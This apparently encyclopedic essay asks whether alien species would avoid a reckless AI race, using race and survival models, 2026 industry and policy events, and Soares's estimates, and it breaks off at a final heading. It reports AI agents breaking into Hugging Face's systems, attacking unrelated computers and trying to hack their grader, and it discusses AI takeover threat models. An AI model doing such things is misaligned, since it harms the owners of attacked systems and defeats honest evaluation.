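# Would alien species avoid an AI race? Social organization and the odds of coordination

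## The question, and how humans compare

Would an alien civilization avoid a reckless race to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI)? This thought experiment draws on evolutionary biology, game theory and AI safety research. It supposes that intelligent species exist on other planets and that some of them eventually learn to build machines that reason and plan better than they do. Humans are nearing that point as a species of about eight billion individuals who raise their own children, live in roughly two hundred states, work for many companies, and compete at every one of these levels. Another species might live in colonies that act almost as one animal, or under a single government, or might simply think more slowly and worry more. The question is whether any such difference would make it less likely to rush.

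People who study AI risk disagree about whether alien species would avoid an AI race. Some suspect that many species would manage better than humans are managing, and one researcher has put a rough number on that guess. Others reply that every species that evolved by natural selection descends from the winners of a long competition, and will still have its rivalries when it develops advanced technology, whatever its social life is like. The question matters even to readers with no interest in alien life. If almost any species would race, the danger comes mostly from the situation, and changing human attitudes will do little to reduce it. If only some would, it is worth knowing which traits make the difference.

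### The basic terms

An AI race is a contest in which rival companies, states or blocs of states hurry to build powerful AI first and cut safety work to do so. Two laboratories that work quickly but still test each system for as long as they would without a competitor are competing but not racing. They start racing when one of them skips a test because the other is close behind.

Much of that safety work concerns the alignment problem, the task of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers train a modern system instead of writing out its aims. They adjust a very large number of internal values until the system does well on its training tasks, but it can do well for reasons its makers never had in mind. An AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend is called misaligned.

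Mild cases have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its AI had broken into the systems of the startup Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed members for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

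An AI takeover is the extreme case, in which a misaligned AI permanently takes control from the species that built it. Permanence separates a takeover from an accident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and its staff could respond, but after a takeover nobody would be able to.

A race leads to an AI takeover only if the species fails to solve the alignment problem. A species could race safely if alignment is easy, and even a patient one could lose control after a century of work if it is extremely hard. Avoiding a race helps in the cases between, where extra time makes AI safer. Researchers have built formal models of how rivalry reduces that time.

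### Hives, single governments and careful minds

Each of the imagined species that matter most to the argument seems to lack something that pushes humans to hurry.

A hive species is a hypothetical intelligent species whose colonies are eusocial or similarly unified. In eusocial colonies, such as those of ants and termites, most members forgo breeding and help raise the offspring of a few. A worker who will never have children has little to gain by getting ahead of her nestmates, so a colony able to build AI might contain no ambitious founders and no factions that profit from being first. This reasoning does not cover how colonies would treat each other.

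A polity is a group with its own government, such as a state or an empire. Earth has many. A single-polity world is a planet whose whole population lives under one government when it becomes able to build powerful AI. Its inhabitants could be as quarrelsome as humans, as long as no group among them has a separate government and foreign rivals. A planet that unites fifty years after it invents powerful AI does not count.

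A species whose individuals think more slowly or more cautiously than humans might still have just as many states and companies. A slow thinker takes longer to make each decision and discovery, while a cautious one gives more weight to what could go wrong. An individual can have either trait without the other.

Alien species, if any exist, may well combine these features. A hive species could also live under one government, and a planet of ordinary humans under one government would be a single-polity world.

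### What can count as evidence

Nobody has observed an alien species, so any answer relies on theory, analogy from Earth and guesswork, which deserve different amounts of trust.

Theory supports conditional claims. If creatures reproduce and pass on traits that vary and affect their success, natural selection will act on them wherever they live. If two rivals each gain by moving first, they face the same incentive whatever their biology. But we cannot learn from theory alone how often such conditions hold, for instance how many intelligent species live in colonies, or how many planets have a single government by the time they have computers.

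Analogies from Earth draw on real cases that biologists and historians have studied closely, such as ant colonies, empires and arms treaties. But ants have never built computers, no empire has governed the whole planet, and all known life on Earth shares a common ancestry. An analogy can show that a social arrangement is possible and what tends to accompany it on Earth, though it is weaker evidence of what accompanies it elsewhere.

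The rest is guesswork, but an informed guess is useful when nothing better exists. Some researchers attach probabilities to their guesses to show how confident they are, which makes the guesses clearer but no better supported.

Humans are the only case we can observe directly, and they make an awkward yardstick. Nobody knows yet whether they will solve the alignment problem or lose control, so we can't compare outcomes. The human case is also a single run of history. After a different twentieth century, humans might have reached the 2020s with one dominant power, or with five, and some of what looks like human nature in the present race may be an accident of who was leading when it began. For now we can compare only conduct: how much speed the leading rivals give up for safety, how many of them do so, and whether anyone can check.

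### The human record up to December 2026

By the fall of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for slower AI development. In his September essay, Amodei argued that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI. He also warned that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI endorsed the plan within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

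Governments were less receptive. President Donald Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The blogger Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Some restraint followed. OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on their safety, at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial training stage, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety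 concerns*, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. Investors did not punish the company that day. Its shares closed 15.9% higher, though one day's trading cannot show why.

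The delay looks much smaller relative to the speed of AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because the company is postponing one training run while its research continues.

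Another of Anthropic's commitments does more. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if the rule held throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like a law that sets an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

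These figures come from one group's model, have wide uncertainty, and can't yet be checked against a real slowdown. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low. Even if it were ten times too low, the postponement would be worth about a month. Lifland also believes that making the risk very small, a far more demanding standard than Amodei's, would take many years of slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalled comparing the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to about 50 when the only safe course is to stop. He changed the 50 to 85 after reading the new commitments.

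Amodei (2026) answered such critics in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful builders can make it safely. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts recruits and customers, leading its rivals to copy those practices. He admits that while the leading company has the most influence over the others, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

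The evidence for this upward race is mixed. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But the blogger thezvi complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Agreements among rivals would count for more than the restraint of one company, and that fall humans made several. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super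 Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All six companies are American. On the same day OpenAI presented products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

International efforts drew in more countries, but seldom those leading in AI. A week before the accord, 20 countries issued a statement at the United Nations asking member states to explore a new institution that could set standards for AI, make verification possible and convene governments when systems cross certain levels of capability. The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). China, India, France and the United Kingdom had not signed either, though some of them may have wanted to lead an initiative of their own (ChannelNews, 2026, *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une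 régulation mondiale*).

France did just that in November, when it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, warn early of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary joined the video conference, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* did not list their governments among the signatories.

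The Paris Call is not binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau had no objection to the text but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up. The United States and China, which lead the race, have coordinated even less, though Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

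*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast, 27% that the pace is about right and 8% that it is too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

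In a second poll, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults in mid-September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that respondents wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Both wishes can be met only if China slows down too, so companies and politicians may not simply be overruling a cautious public. Respondents give up nothing by stating a preference, and both surveys cover a single country, but some of the people in charge have the same two wishes. Amodei wants to slow down and keep the American lead. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown.

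Humans lack a way for each rival to find out what the others are doing. They seem to lack this more than they lack a wish for caution, so a species that only wished for caution more strongly might not behave very differently. OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that they did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Their suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, comes from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

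Humans have solved this kind of problem before when the forbidden act was easy to detect. The New Indian Express drew the parallel with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they could not then reliably detect them from a distance. AI development is more like an underground test, because an inspector outside a data center cannot tell whether it is building the next generation of AI or answering users' questions with an existing model.

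## Two models of how rivalry makes AI dangerous

Rivals who would prefer to slow down may still hurry because of each other. How much they hurry depends on how many rivals there are and how much each minds losing, and both can differ between species. Two mathematical models quantify the effects of these differences. One describes teams that race to build the first powerful AI and decide how much safety to give up. The other describes how long a civilization lasts when many of its members have the means to destroy it.

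### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 exposes everyone to a 30% risk of disaster.

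Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The weight of capability, μ, measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, a weak team that drops every precaution will usually still lose. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can drop every precaution and beat any rival that takes them all.

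In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium, a safety level that no team would want to leave while the others keep to it.

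Suppose every team has settled on s, and one considers cutting its own level by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the team's capability is less than ε below that of its best rival. Since all capabilities between 0 and μ are equally likely, this happens with probability ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning in a rival's place raises the team's expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of s·e. The added chance of winning is therefore worth ε·s·e/μ.

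It also has a cost. The team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

ε·s·e/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(n·e)

If s is above μ/(n·e), the teams gain more than they lose by cutting precautions, so they cut them. If s is below μ/(n·e), they add precautions, because winning is worth little when the winner's AI will probably fail. When μ/(n·e) is above 1, they take every precaution, because s cannot go higher than 1. The equilibrium is therefore s = min(1, μ/(n·e)) and the chance of disaster is 1 − s, which is the result in the 2013 report.

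With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance for five teams drops to 0.2, and two teams take every precaution. Only the product of n and e matters here, so ten teams with e = 0.2 run the same risk as two teams with e = 1. The formula applies only to two or more teams, because a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting safety and so chooses s = 1 for any μ.

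The strongest assumption in the model is that full caution (s = 1) removes all danger, so the alignment problem always has a solution and the only drawback of caution is lost speed. Nobody knows whether that is true. If an AI built with every precaution still failed 30% of the time, an AI built at level s would work with probability 0.7·s. The 0.7 multiplies the gains and losses from changing s equally, so the teams would choose the same s as before. A species with a single team would face a 30% risk instead of none, and five teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.25 would face 44% instead of 20%. If the unavoidable risk were 90%, the two species would face 90% and 92%, so social organization matters less the harder the alignment problem is.

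The model also assumes that every team chooses once and cannot react to the others. All teams feel the same enmity, a disaster hurts them all equally, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, which would describe rivals who prefer a disaster to the other side's win.

### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more cautious than weaker ones. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(n·e − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the next strongest. At e = 1, a leader who is only 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk of disaster to stay ahead.

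The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge when skill counts for more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 3, the chance of disaster is about 0.15 if each team knows only its own capability and 0.30 if both teams know both capabilities. Under private knowledge, only weak teams are reckless, so a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak. Under public knowledge, the winner can be reckless whenever the two best teams are close in capability, which is more likely.

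For the same reason, extra teams can make a race with private knowledge safer. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because five teams are rarely all weak. In the other two cases, adding teams always increases the risk.

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker of two states sometimes win and varies how decisive a small lead is. Ignorance is still never riskier than private knowledge. But public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles the race. Otherwise it is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

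Their example is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. When the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

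The rivals in these models still choose only once, but real rivals can watch each other and respond, which changes the effect of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms can only end up racing. If it is high, restraint is the only stable outcome, even though each firm cares only about its own profits. In between, the same two firms might settle into a race or a truce. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that breaks the truce can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

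This does not contradict the 2013 result, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. A team that knows how strong its rival is knows how hard it must push, whereas a team that sees its rival has slowed down can slow down too. Humans lack the second kind of knowledge, so a species that had it would start with an advantage.

Trust matters as much as observation. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that would each gladly stop if the other did. Each suspects, however, that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two reasonable firms almost always stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

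### More rivals, and how long the race lasts

Most later work also finds that adding rivals adds danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off.

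The economist Gan (2026) modeled a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He started with three laboratories facing a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons are more informative than the percentages. With two laboratories the chance falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. If one rule sets the pace for all the laboratories in their joint interest, the chance falls to 6%, and the most dangerous stretch of development takes 69 months instead of 18. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

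Gan's work also shows that some danger remains even under the common rule, which the assumption about full caution hides. Delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research taught the laboratories nothing, they would not slow down with or without a common rule, because waiting would only prolong the danger. Gan also finds that if every laboratory published each discovery immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Human companies keep secrets, publish late and face foreign rivals, but an alien species whose groups could not hide discoveries from each other would come closer to this ideal.

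Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely the more alike the firms' technologies are. A hostile rival that is far behind poses a separate danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing great powers, and in it a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in this model a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the 2013 model, a wide lead always makes the leader careful, so this effect does not occur.

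*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models which habits spread when teams copy whoever is doing best. Careless teams work v times as fast as careful ones, but each loses everything with probability p. When the prize is near and very large, two careful teams earn half of it each. Two careless teams also split the prize and win it v times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. If p is above 1 − 1/v, teams therefore do better when all are careful than when all are careless.

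But a careful team that meets a careless one gets almost nothing, so caution spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), a much higher threshold. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, recklessness spreads even though every team would do better if all were careful. In this basic version the setback hurts only the careless team, but Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for a near prize when it hurts all the rivals. Adding teams widens the range in which recklessness spreads, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless team. If the prize is very far off, steady earnings matter more than winning and careful teams usually prevail. The 2013 model leaves out the length of the race, which could differ between species for reasons unrelated to temperament, such as how hard AI is for them to invent.

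### Experiments with people and with AI

All these models assume that players calculate well or copy others who have done well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would lose everything if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

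The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the possible loss was likelier, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. In the later rounds, which included 338 players, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move, and people were more likely to play unsafe if they had just seen their rival do so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead.

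The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. If they hold, a species of more cautious individuals might gain less from its caution than one would expect, because position in the race affects behavior more than temperament does. But the players were human, and temperament may vary much less among them than among species.

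Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game in groups of up to five. Some models became more reckless in larger groups and others did not. Several models could recite the rules yet lost track of the state of the game, so the results are weak evidence against the theory that more rivals mean more danger.

### How long civilizations last

The physician John Sotos studied a danger that returns every year, unlike a race, which ends when somebody wins. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) tried to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations. He suggested that most of them may destroy themselves soon after they master biology.

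In his model, E is the number of actors, whether individuals, groups or states, who each control some means of ending their civilization. P is each actor's chance of using it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The civilization survives y years only if every actor refrains every year, which happens with probability (1 − P)^(E·y). Setting this equal to one half gives the median lifetime, the time after which half of such civilizations are gone. When P is small, it is about 0.7/(E·P) years.

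If a civilization has a million actors (E = 10^6), each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying it (P = 10^-9), about one in twenty such civilizations is gone within roughly 50 years and half are gone after about 700. With a thousand actors (E = 10^3) and the same P, it takes about 700,000 years for half to be gone.

Sotos estimated E for Earth in 2018 at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia because of their nuclear arsenals. To show how far biotechnology might raise E, he counted the scientists who had written at least five articles on genetic techniques within eight years and found about 180,000. Machine intelligences with the means to end civilization would also count toward E.

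The model can describe an AI race if E is the number of groups able to build an AI that could take over, and P is the yearly chance that a given group loses control of its AI. Sotos keeps E and P constant, but a species that made progress on the alignment problem would lower P over time, so 700 years is not a forecast. He also treats the groups as independent, although groups in a race affect each other's risks. The models of racing teams account for this by deriving the risk each team takes from the number and hostility of its rivals.

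Sotos gives every actor the same P, which makes any real population look safer than it is. A species with a million very careful actors and one determined to cause ruin would not last the year, even with a low average P.

### Where each kind of species fits

The table places the imagined species in both models. Its entries are guesses, although what follows from each one is ordinary arithmetic.

| Species | Rival teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Actors (E) | Yearly chance (P) |
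|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in 2026 | A few leading companies, mainly in two countries | Probably higher between countries than within them | Few at the frontier, more as the technology spreads | Unknown |
| Hive species with cooperating colonies | 1 | Does not apply | As few as 1 | The chance that the whole makes one fatal mistake |
| Hive species with rival colonies | The number of advanced colonies | Perhaps near 1 | The number of colonies, if workers never act alone | Unknown |
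| Single-polity world | 1 if the government runs all AI work, more if companies compete | Low if a common government limits what winners can take | From 1 to millions, depending on who has access | At best, the government's own chance of error |
| Cautious species | As in a similar species | Lower | As in a similar species | Lower |
| Slow-thinking species | As in a similar species | As in a similar species | As in a similar species | Perhaps lower per year |

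A hive species' risk depends almost entirely on whether its colonies behave as rival teams. If they do, the species can be in more danger than a human-like one with more competitors, even if each colony is united. With μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two colonies with e = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster, while five human-like rivals with e = 0.25 face 20%.

In the 2013 model, a single-polity world is safest if its government runs all the AI work, because a lone team has no reason to cut safety. In Sotos's model, a small E is not enough to make such a world safe, because the risk depends on the product of E and P. One government with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of making a fatal mistake is as dangerous as a million people with a one-in-a-billion chance each. Uniting a planet lengthens its expected life only if the government's chance of error is smaller than the sum of the chances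 it removes.

The 2013 model has no separate variable for caution, but caution affects enmity, e, which is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. If a species dreads disaster more but minds a rival's victory no more than before, e falls. For example, if the drop from success to disaster becomes four times as large for a species with e = 1, while its feelings about losing the race stay the same, its e becomes 0.25. With five teams, its chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 20%. A cautious species can therefore be much safer without liking its rivals any better. But if its fear of defeat grows in the same proportion as its fear of disaster, e doesn't change.

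Slowness, by contrast, does not change the equilibrium in the 2013 model, because nothing in that model depends on time. If every team thinks at a tenth of human speed, each still faces the same choice between safety and score. In Sotos's model, a species that slow might face a tenth of the yearly risk and last ten times as many years, but it would make no more decisions before its end than a fast one.

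## The view that many species would do better than humans

Nate Soares suspects that many alien species have fewer or milder rivals than humans do, which would make them safer from the start if rivalry is what makes AI dangerous. In 2022 Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He made the suggestion in an essay that his colleague Rob Bensinger edited and expanded. The essay mostly argues that humans should one day build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, but that building it with today's methods would end in disaster. Soares expected humanity's current approach to AI to turn out far worse than what a random alien species would do with the same stars.

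### Soares's guess and its numbers

Soares thinks that most technologically advanced species solve their own version of the alignment problem, though he admits he has little argument for this. His sense is that the problem is "hard but not that hard", and he guesses that by the time they reach human-level technology, a fair number of species are smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans are. His one example is a hive mind, which he thinks would have an easier time because it wouldn't need to rush. When a reader questioned whether such species are possible or common, Bensinger replied that the example was probably not central to Soares's reasoning.

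Soares estimated that a third of advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, which he called a wild guess. He was inclined to go lower but didn't, because humans, the only advanced species anyone has observed, seem intent on destroying themselves. He described the essay's probabilities as rough, unstable and off the cuff, and published them because he thinks readers learn more from a shaky number than from the word "unlikely".

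A second estimate in the essay doesn't quite match the first. Soares asked who would end up controlling our region of space if humans somehow never built superintelligence. He gave 50% to an alien species, 30% to a misaligned AI that aliens had built, and 20% to humans. Misaligned AI therefore accounts for 30 of the 80 points that don't go to humans, or 37.5%. A share of one third would have given a split of about 53%, 27% and 20%.

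The gap between 33% and 37.5% probably comes from rounding. Soares warned that some of his numbers would probably turn out to be inconsistent, and the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. It could also arise because one figure counts species and the other counts who reaches us first, since a species that races would get its AI into space sooner. But Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, and a head start of a few centuries makes no difference over such distances.

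### Several ways to be better placed

Soares names the advantages another species might have but doesn't explain how each would help. The best case for these advantages has to rely on guesswork, some of it reasonable.

Humans built computers within about 300,000 years of first appearing, so they may have barely enough intelligence to do it. Natural selection had little time to make them smarter than science requires. A species on a world where industry is hard to start, such as an ocean planet without fire, might keep getting smarter for millions of years before it smelted any metal, if intelligence remained an advantage. It would then face the alignment problem with more intelligence than humans have. But it would also build AI faster. The extra intelligence would help only if it improved the species' ability to control AI more than it sped up AI development, and nobody knows whether it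 would.

Coherence means, roughly, that a creature's beliefs and goals are consistent, so that it acts on what it knows. A more coherent species might find it impossible to call for a slowdown while releasing ever stronger models, as human AI companies did in 2026. But the companies could do this without being incoherent, because they may be in a multipolar trap, where each rival does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. A perfectly coherent company in such a trap would want everyone to slow down but still wouldn't slow down alone. Coherence would therefore help a species more if it had already escaped the trap.

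Better coordination is the advantage most relevant to an AI race, and a species could have it for many reasons, from its biology to its political history.

Soares's reasoning has some force because a species needs only one of these advantages and, with its survival at stake, has every reason to use any it has. Suppose that four advantages each occur in a fifth of species. Then 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%, of species have at least one. This result assumes that the advantages are independent and that each is sufficient by itself.

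The second condition is doubtful, because to survive the invention of AI, a species must notice the danger, slow down, stay slow for long enough, and then solve the problem. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time. A hive that never hurries manages the second step and perhaps the third, but it could still fail to notice the danger.

The most detailed description of a species that completes all four steps comes from fiction. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects passages about a parallel Earth invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. The people of dath ilan are human but far better organized. When their most senior experts on dangerous ideas recognize the threat, they secretly meet the leading legislators and win controls on several major technologies, along with much wider electronic surveillance. About a fifth of the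 world's smartest people appear to retire and go to work on a hidden project. In one story, civilization has a 97% chance of one day reviving its frozen dead, and Yudkowsky has confirmed that he thinks dath ilan would have about the same chance of solving alignment.

Yudkowsky invented these institutions and decided how well they work, so the figure is evidence only of what he thinks would be enough. It is still informative because he is among the most pessimistic people in the field about humanity's actual chances. His pessimism evidently comes less from the difficulty of the problem than from how humans are approaching it, and he thinks creatures with human brains could succeed if they organized themselves differently.

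### Where concern for strangers comes from

Soares also considered how aliens would feel about creatures unlike themselves, and his answer is relevant to how rival groups within one species would treat each other. He attributes humans' wide concern for others to three conditions that happened to occur together in the human past.

Humans were social, so a person's success depended on more than their close relatives, and treating outsiders well was often to their advantage. They were also, in his word, stupid. They could not work out exactly how much each kind act would benefit their genes, so evolution gave them a general feeling of concern instead. Finally, human societies grew large and powerful before natural selection had time to limit this feeling to the cases where it benefited their genes. The feeling could then spread, and many people now care about foreigners, animals and people not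 yet born.

A species that missed one of these conditions might care only about its kin and allies. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. His guess rests on an account of human evolution that is open to dispute.

If he is right, two of the species he expects to do well have a less obvious disadvantage. In a hive, nearly everything that affects whether a worker's genes are passed on happens within the kin group, so the first condition is missing. A much smarter species might calculate the return on each kindness, and so lack the second. If such a species has several rival groups, each may see another's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. In the 2013 race model, that means an enmity close to 1, where the risk is highest. A hive species would avoid this if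 all its colonies acted as one, which depends on its biology.

But cooperation doesn't require affection. Soares imagines ant-like aliens who would happily kill humans but keep a treaty with them because humans are well defended. Self-interested species can keep any agreement that benefits them, as long as each side can check on the other. A selfish but clever species might therefore be better than humans at treaties with inspections and worse at anything that depends on goodwill, as most of the human pledges of 2026 did.

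### From "no race" to "no takeover"

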